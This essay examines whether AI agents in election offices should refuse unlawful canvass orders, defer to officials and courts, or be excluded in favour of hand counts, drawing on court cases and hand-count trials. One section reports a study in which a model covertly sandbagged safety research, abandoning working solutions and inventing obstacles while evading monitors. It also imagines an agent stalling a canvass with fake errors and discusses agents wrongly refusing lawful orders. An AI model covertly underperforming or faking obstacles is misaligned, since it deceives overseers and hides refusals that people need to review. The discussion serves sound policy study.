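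Some of the weaknesses persist in 2026. The frontier models in *Confidently Wrong* and *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* still had trouble with exceptions, which are common in canvass law.

Even a very accurate agent would refuse more lawful orders than unlawful ones, because unlawful orders are rare. Suppose agents across a state receive 10,000 orders in one election, ten of them unlawful, and misjudge 1 percent of each kind. They would probably refuse all ten unlawful orders, but they would also refuse about 100 lawful ones, so only about one refusal in eleven would be justified. In practice, an agent would rarely misjudge a routine order, such as adding up a column, and would make most of its mistakes on the unusual orders that matter here. If every county used the same model, the agents would tend to make the same mistakes on the same day.

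These figures are invented, but they suggest that a refusal should be easy for someone else to review. Pausing one task and explaining why would usually do little harm if a lawyer could answer within the hour, though the harm would grow as a deadline approached. An agent that locked the board out of its returns could do far more harm than the order it was resisting.

### Open refusal and quiet obstruction

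People can review an agent's refusal only if the agent discloses it. In "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks" (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, described in one version as safety research and in the other as research to make models more capable. The model completed about 10 percent of the graded items under the safety description and about 16 percent under the other. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap.

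OpenAI associated the drop with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some of those doubts were reasonable, since the tasks included teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI concluded that openly refusing many of the tasks would arguably have been right. But the company's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

The experiment shows that a model can respond to an objectionable order by working badly. It did not involve elections, and a difference of six percentage points on hard coding tasks does not predict how a model would handle a canvass. In an election office, such an agent might report that a file would not open, or keep rechecking figures until the deadline passed, and the board might blame the software. Worse, the agent could do the same with a lawful order that it had misjudged, and no lawyer or court would know there was a refusal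 to review. OpenAI detected the gap by comparing many matched tasks, which a county with only one canvass could not do.

Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to be open about declining a task and never to pass off deliberately weakened work as complete. It also says Claude's conscientious objection should consist mainly of not taking part, without trying to steer the outcome. An election agent following this guidance would name the order it will not carry out, cite the law it relies on, leave the returns untouched and available, and continue the rest of the canvass at full effort. It should not alter the board's files, contact voters or delay other work to gain leverage.

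### The test case

In the invented county, an agent that predicts court rulings would look for any statute or decision that lets a county board drop whole precincts after a complete canvass. It would find none, but it would find many rulings that treat certification as a ministerial duty, so it would predict with high confidence that a court would hold the order unlawful. It would decline to prepare the altered certificate, give its reasons, and offer the board one with the full totals. An agent that relied on its own reading of the law might reach the same answer, but that would depend more on how good the memo was.

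The refusal alone would not save the votes, because the majority could ask a clerk to prepare the altered certificate or type it themselves. But a person would then have to do it, after the majority had received a written explanation of why it was unlawful, and that explanation could become evidence in court.

This agent would handle the Georgia precinct with three excess ballots better than fixed code would. It could recognise that the statute gives officials discretion, check that they had completed the required investigation, and accept a decision to exclude the precinct even if it would have decided otherwise. It could also distinguish that case from an attempt to extend the same power to a group of precincts with no excess ballots.

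The agent's answer would be much less certain if a state agency had adopted a new rule supporting the majority's order and no court had yet reviewed it. The agent might predict a 60 percent chance that a court would strike the rule down. It would then have to either override a rule that is formally in force, based on a forecast that could easily be wrong, or remove thousands of votes under a rule that will probably not survive.

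A lawful order can look much like the unlawful one. Suppose staff had uploaded one precinct's memory card twice, and the board told the agent to remove the duplicate. That order would also lower the winner's total shortly before the deadline. An agent that had learned to distrust any instruction to remove votes might refuse, leaving a false result in place. The agent would therefore need to check the upload records before judging whether the order was lawful.

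## The view that an election agent should follow the responsible official and the courts

An agent that judges the law for itself will sometimes refuse a lawful order, and software will then overrule an elected board. People who consider this the bigger danger think the agent should do what the legally responsible official says unless a court has ruled otherwise, and leave legal arguments to lawyers and judges.

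### Why software should not overrule an official

Voters can remove an elected clerk, and a judge can question the clerk under oath, order the clerk to act and penalize disobedience. A judge who disagreed with an election agent could only order the county to work around it. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to refuse unlawful orders partly because nobody can punish an agent. But if an agent carries out an order openly and records who gave it, a court can more easily punish that person.

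An agent that could veto officials' orders would also give power to the company that trained it. Suppose 60 counties in one state used the same company's model, and the company had trained it to refuse orders it classified as unlawful. The company's staff would largely decide how the canvass statute applied in all 60, without being elected or legally authorized to do so. The company might also have a stake in the results, since some candidates might want to regulate it.

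Governments already settle what the law means inside an office by having superiors interpret it and subordinates follow. An order that Trump signed in February 2025 makes the legal interpretations of the president and the attorney general binding on employees of the federal executive branch. In Ohio, county election boards must follow the secretary of state's directives. Without this rule, the state's 88 counties could each apply the same statute differently. The courts still have the final word over a president's opinion of what the law requires, as Brookings' *Does President Trump have the authority to nationalize voting* points out.

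Local officials who have refused to certify results since 2020 have often relied on their own reading of the law. A state that tells these officials to certify the results and take their objections to court would find it awkward to defend software that acts on its own reading of the law.

### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

AI companies argued publicly about a broader version of this question in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, Axios, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will eventually hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. According to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026), Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against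 losing "agency and control".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes", in a post quoted by Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he also accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning. But he did not address his earlier remarks, cited by Axios, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI.

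Amodei's distinction is useful here, although the dispute was about much more powerful systems than a county would need. Adding up precinct returns is a task, while overruling the board that ordered the count looks more like governing. His appeal to democratic processes is harder to apply. In the invented county, both the board's majority and the people in the dropped precincts could say that their votes were the democratic process.

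### Which official to follow

A county election board answers to state officials and state courts. Congress can change the rules for federal elections, and federal courts can enforce those rules and the Constitution. The president is not the county board's superior, but Trump has twice issued executive orders that would change how states run elections.

The first, Executive Order 14248 of March 2025, sought to require proof of citizenship from people registering to vote and to stop states counting mail ballots that arrive after election day. In testimony that July, the election-law scholar Levitt (2025) said some parts were within the president's power but the vast majority violated federal law. Judges had already begun to block it:

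- In April 2025, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly in Washington, D.C., blocked the proof-of-citizenship requirement. She ruled that the president could not direct the Election Assistance Commission, an independent agency, to impose it, according to State Democracy Defenders Fund's *VICTORY for Voters* (2025), a press release from the plaintiffs' side. She left three other parts in place, including the deadline for mail ballots, as Fox News reported.
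- In June 2025, Judge Denise Casper in Boston blocked both the citizenship requirement and the deadline in a case brought by a group of states.
- On 24 June 2026, Casper made her ruling permanent. She wrote that the Constitution "does not grant the President any specific powers over elections", according to ABC News' *Judge permanently blocks Trump EO requiring proof of citizenship to vote* (2026).

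The administration has appealed. Wake Up To Politics' *The Next Supreme Court Ruling to Watch* (2026) reported in August that an appeals court would hear arguments on 9 December 2026 about Casper's preliminary ruling only.

The second, Executive Order 14399 of March 2026, directed federal agencies to compile lists of citizens eligible to vote and the Postal Service to deliver mail ballots only to people on approved lists. On 25 June, Judge Indira Talwani in Boston blocked those provisions in 23 states and the District of Columbia (Xinhua, *U.S. judge blocks Trump executive order on voting rules*, 2026). An appeals court kept her ruling in force a month later (Bynum, *US appeals court upholds injunction that blocks Trump's order*, 2026). Three days later, a different appeals court, in Washington, refused to block the same order in another case (National Constitution Center, *Trump mail voting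 executive order on Supreme Court’s radar*, 2026).

On 24 August the Supreme Court lifted Talwani's block because the states had not shown an injury concrete and imminent enough for a court to hear their claims before the election (JURIST, *US Supreme Court lifts block on Trump mail voting executive order*, 2026). The Court did not decide whether the order was lawful. California's secretary of state announced the same day that the state's election rules remained in effect.

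By then the dispute was moving to the Postal Service's own rule for carrying out the order, under which it would refuse to deliver ballots unless states supplied voter lists and put certain barcodes on the envelopes. A judge in Boston blocked the rule in early September, and on 14 September the Supreme Court left that block in place, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court rejects Trump's mail voting restrictions for this year's midterms* (2026). Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought there was a fair prospect that the Postal Service had the authority to make the rule, but not that election officials had time to apply it in 2026. Two justices dissented. The case has now returned to the lower courts, and a separate challenge to the citizenship lists was awaiting a ruling on 11 November, according to Hutzler (2026), in *The midterms are over, but Trump’s legal assault on voting continues*. (Hutzler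 writes for Democracy Docket, a news site that opposes the order.)

A county's agent that obeyed the highest-ranking official would have followed the president on both occasions, which would mostly have conflicted with later court rulings. Steele (2026) found in *Here’s What 34 Courts Have Said About the Trump Administration’s Attempts* that courts had ruled overwhelmingly against the administration in election cases, though Steele's employer, the Brennan Center, is challenging the 2026 order. An agent that treated the August decision as approval of the order would also have been wrong. But an agent could not safely ignore everything from Washington, because federal statutes and federal court orders bind counties. County staff also had a personal reason to worry, since the 2026 order threatened state and local officials with prosecution, according to beSpacific's *The Fight to Protect Elections*.

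The county would prevent most of this confusion by writing down, before the election, who may instruct the agent at each step. In California, the list would name the county's election official and, above that official, the secretary of state. A presidential order would go to the county's lawyer.

### When courts disagree

In November 2024, Allison Riggs, a Democratic justice on the North Carolina Supreme Court, kept her seat by 734 votes out of more than 5.5 million. Her Republican opponent, Jefferson Griffin, was a judge on the state's Court of Appeals. Recounts confirmed her lead, but Griffin challenged more than 60,000 ballots.

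Most of the ballots Griffin challenged came from voters whose registration records appeared to lack a driver's licence number or the last four digits of a Social Security number. A smaller group came from military and overseas voters who had not sent a copy of their photo ID, though a State Board of Elections rule exempted them from doing so. A few hundred came from overseas citizens who had never lived in North Carolina, such as the adult children of former residents. Griffin argued that these votes should not count because the State Board had misread state law before the election, so he did not need to show that the voters had lied about who they were.

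The case passed through the courts on which the two candidates served, although neither took part as a judge. The table shows what an agent would have done on each date if it simply followed the latest court order.

| Date | Decision | What the agent would have done |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2024 | The State Board dismisses Griffin's protests. | Follow the Board, since no court has ruled, and prepare a certificate for Riggs. |
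| 7 January 2025 | The state Supreme Court halts certification. | Withhold the certificate. |
| 7 February | A trial judge upholds the Board's decision. | Issue the certificate, although the January order is still in force. |
| 4 April | The Court of Appeals gives most of the challenged voters 15 business days to supply what is missing and rejects the votes of people who never lived in the state. | Start contacting more than 60,000 voters and take the rejected votes out of the total. |
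| 7 April | The state Supreme Court pauses that ruling. | Stop, and restore the votes. |
| 11 April | The state Supreme Court saves the ballots with incomplete registration records, but gives the overseas voters without ID 30 days to provide it. It lets the rejection of the never-resident voters stand. | Contact the overseas voters and take the never-resident votes out again. |
| 12 April | Federal judge Richard Myers lets this process go ahead but forbids certification until he rules. | Continue, and withhold the certificate. |
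| 22 April | A federal appeals court halts the process. | Stop contacting voters. |
| 5 May | Myers orders the Board to certify the original count, but suspends his order for seven days to allow an appeal. | Prepare Riggs's certificate, and issue it too early if it overlooks the suspension. |

Myers, a Trump appointee, ruled that discarding these votes after the election, under rules the voters could not have known about, would violate the US Constitution. Griffin conceded on 7 May, and the Board issued Riggs's certificate the following week, six months after the election.

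The agent would have made its worst mistake on 7 February, by following the trial judge's ruling because it was the newest. The state Supreme Court had said its halt would last until all appeals were over, and a competent election lawyer would have known that the halt still applied. Understanding each court's authority also resolves much of the apparent contradiction between them. The state Supreme Court has the last word on what North Carolina's statutes mean, but a federal court can stop the state from applying them in a way that violates the Constitution. The agent therefore needs to know which orders are in force, whom they bind and what they cover, as well as when they were issued.

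Even the responsible official changed during the case. The legislature had moved the power to appoint the State Board from the Democratic governor to the Republican state auditor. A trial court struck down that law in April 2025, but a week later an appeals court let it take effect, and on 1 May the auditor appointed a new Board with a Republican majority. An agent still taking instructions from the old members on 2 May would have been following people who no longer had authority.

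The case also supports deference, because an agent that relied on predicting court rulings would have struggled. The state's highest court and the federal judge reached different results on the overseas ballots, so the agent would have had to predict which court's ruling would stand. The Board's staff did not need to make that prediction, because they withheld the certificate while the courts told them to and issued it once the courts allowed them to.

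### A workable version

Under a sensible version of this view, the agent would follow the responsible official unless a court order in force required otherwise, and it would log and escalate every conflict. The county's lawyer, or another named person, would confirm what each new court order required before the agent acted on it. If two officials gave conflicting instructions, the agent would take the question to whoever state law places above them both.

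The agent should also prefer steps that a later ruling can reverse. In North Carolina, officials could have removed the challenged votes and later restored them, because the state can trace early and absentee ballots to individual voters. An agent could keep totals both with and without those votes. A certificate of election is much harder to take back once the winner has taken office.

The agent has to report a strange instruction to somebody outside the group that gave it, because reporting a board's instruction only to the board would achieve little. The county could require the agent to notify the county's lawyer and the state's chief election official whenever an instruction would remove canvassed votes or change the winner. The board's majority should not be able to turn those notices off.

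### The test case

In the hypothetical county, the board is the responsible body, and no court has ruled on its order to drop the precincts. An agent that deferred to the board would prepare a certificate naming the wrong winner.

An agent following the better version of this view would first send the order, the lawyer's memo and both sets of totals to the county's lawyer and the state's chief election official. With three days left, the state official could direct the board to include the precincts, or the state or the winning candidate could ask a judge for mandamus. A judge might well rule in time, and the agent would then follow the ruling. But if nobody acted before the deadline, the agent would prepare the false certificate. The voters in those precincts would have good evidence for a lawsuit, but they would still have to win it.

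If "unless a court has ruled otherwise" covers only orders addressed to this board, the agent has no ground to refuse. If it also covers earlier rulings against other boards, the agent could refuse immediately, because courts have repeatedly held that certification is a ministerial duty. But someone must then decide whether those rulings apply to this memo's new theory. If the agent decides, it is again judging the law for itself. The county's lawyer could decide instead, provided the lawyer is available and does not simply side with the majority.

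Deference works better when the law is unsettled. If a state agency had adopted a rule supporting the board and no court had reviewed it, the agent would follow the rule, notify the same people and keep both totals, without having to act on a 60 percent forecast. It would also accept a Georgia board's decision to exclude the one precinct with three excess ballots.

If staff had uploaded a memory card twice and the board told the agent to remove the duplicate, the agent would do so, and the total would be right. But it would have obeyed because the board gave the order and nobody with more authority had stopped it, and it would eventually obey the order to drop the precincts for the same reason.

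## The view that people should count and certify without AI

A county that gives no part of the count to an AI agent never has to decide whose orders the agent should follow. People who hold this view usually start by arguing that voters should be able to see and understand how officials reached a result. Software makes that harder, because few voters or clerks could find an error in it.

*SOBA* (2011), a paper on auditing individual ballots, reports that a programming error in Carteret County, North Carolina, permanently lost more than 4,000 votes in 2004. In 2005, Harri Hursti repeatedly showed that a person with access to a scanner's memory card could hack its count.

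Some critics worry more about the companies that make the machines. Pingel (2025), in *I asked AI what policies undermine American elections*, a commentary for the America First Policy Institute, complains of outdated software, foreign parts and little government oversight of how vendors build the equipment. Pingel wants paper records that people can read. (The commentary takes its list of threats from a chatbot and praises the chatbot as unbiased, so distrust of voting machines does not always extend to AI.)

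*A Democracy Cannot Run on an AI Model*, a Fulcrum article that also appeared in Common Dreams, argues that a system should not make the final decision on whether a ballot counts if the public cannot examine its rules and error rates. The article notes that AI is not yet counting votes, and calls counting "a trust problem" as well as a mathematical one. Its writer studies health information and has seen AI systems cite research that does not exist.

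### Hand counts, AI bans and paper checks

People with these worries support different policies. Hand-count campaigners would stop using scanners. Others would forbid AI but keep the scanners, which officials can test before an election. The Fulcrum article comes close to a more permissive policy, which would allow AI wherever people can check its work against paper ballots.

The case for the permissive policy rests on what election researchers call software independence, which means that an undetected software fault cannot cause an undetectable error in the outcome. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) recommends voter-verified paper ballots as an excellent way to achieve this, because people can always recount them by hand, but it also notes that people make mistakes in hand counts.

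Arizona's legislature chose the middle policy in 2023, when it passed a bill to keep AI and "learning software" out of every machine used in the state's elections (Arizona House of Representatives, *SB 1565*). The bill also covered the check of a mail voter's affidavit, so it would have ruled out AI for comparing signatures (Arizona Legislature, 2023). The governor vetoed it. A Senate committee approved a similar ban the next year (Arizona State Senate, *Fact Sheet for S.B. 1360*, 2024). In 2026 the governor vetoed SB 1037, another bill on voting equipment, which dealt with software, internet access and custody of the machines.

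As of late 2026, no state appears to have a law that specifically bans AI from counting ballots, though a clause in a state's equipment rules would be easy to miss. Two Wyoming bills from February, *Election purity and hand count-2* (Wyoming Legislature, 2026) and its House counterpart, would have gone further than such a ban by requiring hand counts and prohibiting voting machines. Georgia has a narrower law against counting votes from QR codes, which voters cannot read. It was due to take effect in July 2026, but Thanawala and Brumback (2026) reported in *Georgia's QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms* that lawmakers had found no replacement and postponed the change until 2028.

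A ban also needs a workable definition of AI. The Arizona House summary uses a federal definition that covers any machine-based system able to make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. A scanner that decides whether a faint mark is a vote might fit that definition. If it does, a legislature that wanted to keep scanners would have to exempt them.

### Hand-count campaigns since 2022

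Nye County, Nevada, set out to count about 20,000 ballots by hand in November 2022. Its interim clerk, Mark Kampf, still used a tabulating machine for the official result. Miller (2023), in *Public Comment by Edmond “Buddy” Miller*, describes the hand count as highly disruptive. (Miller, a lawyer, worked for Nevada Democrats during that election and opposes hand counts except as part of an audit.)

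The counters started before election day and read each vote aloud. This let observers follow the count, but it also let them learn who was ahead while people were still voting, which Nevada law forbids. The Nevada Supreme Court's *Order Granting Motion for Clarification* (2022) repeated the court's concern about this, and the secretary of state stopped the count after two days. Nevada later drafted a rule requiring counters to work silently, which would keep early results secret but give observers less to check.

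The Nevada Independent reported that two groups observed by Associated Press reporters in Nye each took about three hours to count 50 ballots. Counting resumed after the polls closed and sped up to about 2,000 ballots a day, according to Kampf, but the county had counted only 17,700 of 20,890 ballots by the certification deadline.

Reports of Nye's accuracy differ widely. *Election Night Hand Counts* (2023), by Verified Voting, a nonprofit that favours scanners combined with audits of paper ballots, cites a discrepancy of nearly 25 percent after one day. According to the Pahrump Valley Times' *Nye clerk blames ACLU for delaying hand counts*, Kampf reported 99.89 percent agreement with the machines after more than 12,000 ballots had been counted. Kampf had sent many ballots back for recounting, so the later figure probably describes corrected tallies.

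Shasta County, California, cancelled its voting-machine contract in 2023, and its supervisors asked for a plan to count by hand. The county clerk, Cathy Darling Allen, estimated that counting every ballot after election day would take about 1,200 extra workers and at least $1.65 million in wages. For a primary with about 53,000 ballots, the estimate was 375 extra staff and $658,925, according to the States United Democracy Center's *The Reality of Full Hand Counts* (2023). Darling Allen opposed the plan, but the estimates had some basis in practice, since experienced staff in one mock election took an average of 75 minutes to count 25 ballots.

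In Texas, county parties decide how to count their own primaries. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that Gillespie County Republicans used 350 people and more than 2,300 hours of work to count about 8,000 ballots by hand in March 2024. That is about 17 minutes of labour per ballot. The party then had to correct errors in 12 of 13 precincts. Votebeat's *Despite fewer ballots than in 2024, the Gillespie County GOP’s second hand* (2026) and an earlier report in The Texas Tribune (2024) say that one election judge, Scott Netherland, realised after finishing that he had miscounted the totals in seven races, then checked other precincts and found clearly inaccurate totals there too. Texas did not require an audit of the hand count, so nobody knows whether other errors remained.

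The Texas Tribune reports that the count cost more than $40,000, compared with roughly $7,000 in 2020, when the party used machines. The gap would probably be smaller if the 2020 figure included the county's equipment. Gillespie's machines cost about $20,000 a year, including licences, support and the purchase price spread over their 15-year life, plus around $6,000 to program each election. But the county can use them in every election.

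Three mid-sized counties tried again in March 2026:

- Gillespie Republicans counted just under 3,000 ballots and left the early votes to machines. The last precinct still did not report until 2:47 a.m. Officials said the count went more smoothly than in 2024.
- In Eastland County, some workers quit around midnight, and others could not read the tally sheets they left behind. An election judge locked one precinct's totals inside a sealed ballot box, and the county needed a court order to open it, according to Votebeat's *Eastland’s hand count of Republican primary ballots stretched into Wednesday* (2026).
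- Calhoun County Republicans had about 100 people to count 3,153 ballots and missed the state's 24-hour deadline. The results reached the state on Friday, three days after the election, as reported in Votebeat's *Calhoun County Republicans miss state-mandated results deadline because of hand counting* (2026).

Eastland's decision also affected people before they voted. Everyone had to vote at a neighbourhood polling place instead of choosing any site in the county, and workers at the courthouse sent at least 89 people elsewhere. Only three of nine Republican precincts had a machine for disabled voters.

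Dallas County Republicans considered a hand count too. The Texas Tribune's *Dallas County GOP’s push to hand-count 2026 ballots could upend voting* (2025) reported a former party chair's estimate that counting more than 70,000 ballots would cost over $1 million. The new chairman, Allen West, said the size of the task should not deter the party. He later dropped the plan over cost and logistics, according to Votebeat's *Dallas County Republicans abandon plan to hand-count ballots in March primary* (2025).

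### How accurately people and scanners count

In *Post-Election Auditing Effects of Procedure and Ballot Type on Manual Counting Accuracy* (2012), Goggin, Byrne and Gilbert had teams count two races on 120 ballots by hand. In some teams, one member read each vote aloud, another checked the reading, and two more kept tallies. In others, three people sorted the ballots into stacks, one race at a time, and each kept a tally. Rice University's *Hand counts of votes may cause errors, says new Rice U. study* (2012) gives error rates of 0.5 to 1 percent for reading aloud and up to 2 percent for sorting. Overall, 47 percent of the teams got at least one candidate's total wrong, and the average error in a candidate's total was 1.4 percent. The experiment did not include a scanner for comparison.

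*Learning from Recounts*, by Ansolabehere, Burden and colleagues, compares hand counting with scanning, using Wisconsin's statewide recounts of 2011 and 2016. It treats the recount as correct and adds up the differences in each reporting unit, usually a ward, without letting an extra vote in one ward cancel a missing vote in another. The original counts were off by 0.21 percent in 2011 and 0.59 percent in 2016, or 0.17 percent in 2016 without write-in votes. Scanners had counted more accurately than people. However, nobody assigned the methods at random, so other differences between places may explain part of the gap. Most of the errors were administrative, such as copying a number wrongly, and a county that scans its ballots can make those too.

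A study of New Hampshire elections from 1946 to 2002 found that first counts and recounts differed by 0.5 percent for scanned ballots and 0.9 percent for hand-counted ones, according to Wisconsin Watch (2022). The Columbian attributes a figure of 8 percent for New Hampshire hand counts to Ansolabehere. That figure is hard to reconcile with 0.9 percent and may measure something else.

More recent checks also support the accuracy of machine counts. *New research shows 2020 U.S. vote counts were extraordinarily accurate* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study of post-election audits in 856 jurisdictions across 27 states. In the 2026 Republican runoff for US Senate, the Travis County Clerk in Texas recorded identical hand and machine totals for both candidates at three polling places.

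Hand counting is still useful. In a recount, people can take more time over a single contest while observers watch, and researchers trust the result enough to measure scanners against it. In a 2022 primary in DeKalb County, Georgia, a procedural error caused scanners to miscount one race. Staff counted roughly 16,000 ballots by hand and corrected the reported outcome, according to Verified Voting.

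### A ballot with 40 contests

American ballots are unusually long. Most places that still count by hand have fewer than 1,000 registered voters, according to Verified Voting's *Hand Counted Paper Ballots*, and often have fewer contests. Glasscock County, Texas, with 813 voters, had 14 contests in November 2022, while Shasta had 42.

Mohave County, Arizona, tested hand counting of long ballots in June 2023. Over three eight-hour days, seven experienced workers counted 850 test ballots with about 36 races each. They made 46 errors in about 30,600 entries, or 0.15 percent. Sometimes the caller named the wrong candidate and both watchers missed it. The county's report, which Miller attached to his submission, allows three minutes per ballot and estimates that hand counting three elections in 2024 would cost an extra $1.1 million. The test averaged 1.7 minutes per ballot, so the estimate may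 be too high, although neither per-ballot figure includes time to recount races with errors.

Suppose each of the 60,000 ballots in the invented county had 40 contests. Three minutes for 36 races is five seconds per race, which gives:

- 60,000 ballots × 40 contests = 2.4 million entries
- 2.4 million entries × 5 seconds = about 3,333 hours for one team
- 3,333 hours × 7 people = about 23,300 hours of paid work

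The county would need 70 teams, or 490 people, to finish in six eight-hour days, roughly the time Georgia allows before certification. At the faster pace of the actual test, it would need 40 teams, or 280 people. At Mohave's rate of $14 an hour, wages would come to about $327,000 at the slower pace or $184,000 at the faster one. Six teams could count the disputed two-candidate race alone in two days, even at the slower pace.

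At Mohave's error rate, the full count would start with about 3,600 wrong entries, or 90 per contest. If all 90 in the disputed race moved a vote from the winner to the loser, the 900-vote lead would fall to 720. The 1.4 percent average error that Goggin and colleagues found is more worrying, because if the winner's total were too low by that much and the loser's too high, the lead would shrink to 60. Errors by dozens of teams would partly cancel out, but some of the 40 contests would probably be much closer than this one.

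### Whether an accurate count persuades the loser

An election has to give the losing side a reason to accept the result. An AI agent could count every vote correctly and still not give them that reason. If hand counting did, some voters might reasonably accept its drawbacks.

There is little evidence that hand counting makes residents more confident in elections. Bruce Campbell, then Gillespie's Republican chairman, told The Texas Tribune that greater confidence was worth the money, but he could not say whether confidence had risen. Neill Northington, who says he was the first to propose the 2024 count, opposed repeating it because the first had shown no meaningful difference in the outcomes. "I don't need the bank to keep a paper ledger for me," he told Votebeat. Many of his neighbours apparently disagreed, as Campbell, who had come to consider hand counting unnecessary, was losing his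 primary 61 to 39 to a candidate aligned with its supporters.

Slow counting can also create suspicion. Vaz and colleagues found in 2025 that the order in which officials report partial results can affect people's belief in fraud. Transparent Replications' *Report #14* re-examined this finding in a new experiment. A hand count that lasts for days gives officials more partial results to report.

People do not seem to automatically distrust election algorithms. In the survey experiments in *Signed, Sealed, Counted?*, Americans trusted automated and human checks of mail-ballot signatures about equally. But they had no clear idea how confident a system should be before it rejects a ballot. They also tended to blame election officials more than algorithms for mistakes, though this varied with the kind of error and the respondent's party. An official who used an AI agent could therefore expect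 to take much of the blame for its errors.

The survey asked about signatures, and few respondents would have been thinking of a lost election. A candidate who blamed a defeat on an AI agent might change opinions quickly. Many Republicans came to distrust voting machines after Trump and others claimed that the machines had manipulated the 2020 vote, although no evidence has emerged that they did. Voters also take a more favourable view of what they can see. The MIT Election Data and Science Lab reports that people are much more confident about their own vote than about the process nationwide.

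Explaining the safeguards may help more than changing who counts the votes. In an experiment reported by Scientific American, 10.6 percent of people who had read simple explanations of voting security believed false statements about elections, compared with 19.5 percent of a control group. However, persuading people in a study is much easier than persuading them to accept a narrow defeat.

The objection to AI is stronger for some tasks than for others. If an agent adds up the precinct totals a county has published, the losing campaign can check the sum in a spreadsheet without trusting the agent. The campaign cannot as easily check an agent's judgements about thousands of signatures or unclear marks. Distrust is therefore a better reason to keep AI out of those judgements than out of the addition.

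### The test case

In the hypothetical county, a ban on AI would send the board's order and the lawyer's memo to a clerk. The clerk might recognise the order as unlawful, fear prosecution and refuse, but might also comply out of belief in the memo or need for the job. Keeping AI out removes the danger of a compliant AI agent, but a person must still decide whether to carry out the order.

A hand count would add witnesses. The people who counted each precinct would know its total and could notice if it was missing from the county's result. But they could not stop the board from leaving it out, because someone at the county office would still have to combine the tally sheets.

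People can also leave out votes at that stage without being ordered to. In Wisconsin's 2011 state supreme court election, a data-entry error left the city of Brookfield out of the first count. Ansolabehere and colleagues cite a newspaper report that the correction gained David Prosser about 7,500 votes and put him ahead. An ordinary program that checked the returns against an official list, as in the fixed-rules procedure, could have caught the omission.

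Under the policy that allows AI only where people can check its work against paper, the agent could prepare the totals while people audited the ballots and signed the certificate. The auditors would have to work from the original list of precincts. If they used the board's shortened list, they could confirm that the scanners had read every remaining ballot correctly without ever looking at the precincts the board had dropped.

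## Whether the 2020 alternate-elector plan could be recognised as unlawful at the time

The board in the invented county had a lawyer's memo supporting it. In December 2020, real memos led Republicans in seven states that Biden had won to sign certificates casting those states' electoral votes for Trump. Supporters call these people alternate or contingent electors, while prosecutors and much of the press call them fake electors. No AI agent took part, but a state election office could one day use one to prepare and send electors' papers, and somebody could give it a similar certificate with a memo arguing that it should count. How the agent should respond depends partly on what a careful reader could have known in 2020.

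### Hawaii in 1960

The lawyers' main precedent, Hawaii's 1960 presidential election, was real. *How to Decide a Very Close Election for Presidential Electors* (Take Care, 2020) recounts that the first returns put Richard Nixon ahead of John F. Kennedy by 141 votes out of 184,869, and the acting governor certified Nixon's three electors on 28 November. Democrats wanted a recount, and Judge Ronald Jamieson ordered one to begin on 14 December. By 18 December, with only some precincts recounted, Kennedy led by 55 votes.

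Electors across the country had to vote the next day. The Constitution requires them all to vote on the same day, so a slate that waited for the recount to end might have voted too late to be counted. The rule on late votes is uncertain. A blizzard delayed Wisconsin's electors by a day in 1856, and Congress argued about their votes for most of two days without settling the question. To avoid that risk, both slates met at the Hawaii capitol and voted.

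Jamieson ruled on 28 December that Kennedy had won Hawaii by 105 votes. The governor, a Republican, signed a new certificate on 4 January, and it reached Congress on the morning of the count. Nixon, presiding as vice president, suggested counting Kennedy's votes "without the intent of establishing a precedent", and nobody objected. Kennedy had enough votes to win without Hawaii. According to Raw Story, Politico later found that Jamieson had treated the Democratic electors' meeting as a key step and had not suggested it was fraud.

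### From preserving a claim to blocking the count

Kenneth Chesebro, an appellate lawyer helping Trump's campaign in Wisconsin, applied this precedent to the 2020 election in *The Real Deadline for Settling a State's Electoral Votes* (2020), a memo dated 18 November for James Troupis, who led the campaign's legal challenge there. Chesebro argued that Trump's electors should vote on 14 December so that Congress could count their votes if a court, or perhaps the legislature, later found that Trump had won. He conceded that this "may seem odd" for a candidate who was behind. He also cited a Wisconsin statute that bars officials from issuing a certificate of election until recounts and appeals are over.

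This advice was close to what Kennedy's electors had done and is hard to call unlawful. In his account of Hawaii, Chesebro reported that Nixon's electors held the governor's certificate on the day they voted, and that a court ordered a statewide recount the same day. But he did not mention that a partial recount had already put Kennedy ahead, which was in the Take Care post he cited as his source.

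Chesebro may have had broader aims even then. According to a timeline by Just Security, an online law and policy journal, he told Troupis on 15 November that state legislators could make findings that Trump's supporters in Congress could use to "cast doubt" on Biden's electoral votes.

By 6 December, Chesebro's plan no longer depended on Trump winning in court. In *Important That All Trump-Pence Electors Vote on December 14* (2020), he described how the campaign might keep Biden below the 270 electoral votes needed to win, "even if Trump has not managed by then to obtain court decisions" in his favour. Trump's electors would have to vote in all six states the campaign was contesting. In each state, at least one lawsuit that might plausibly cost Biden its electoral votes would have to be pending on 6 January. The vice president would then have to claim sole power to count the votes, regardless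 of the Electoral Count Act of 1887.

Congress counts the states' votes in alphabetical order, so Trump would have led 12–0 after Alabama and Alaska, just before the count reached Arizona, the first contested state. If the vice president counted none of the 79 votes from the six contested states, Trump would still have led 232–227 at the end. Biden would have had to go to the Supreme Court while behind in the count. Chesebro thought the plan could be worthwhile even if the Court would probably rule against it, because the delay would draw attention to the campaign's allegations and give the campaign more time to win lawsuits. He called the strategy "bold" and "controversial" and said he was "not necessarily advising" it.

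He also suggested presenting the electors' vote to the public as "a routine measure". He thought the electors might do better to meet in private, perhaps with journalists present, so that protesters could not disrupt them.

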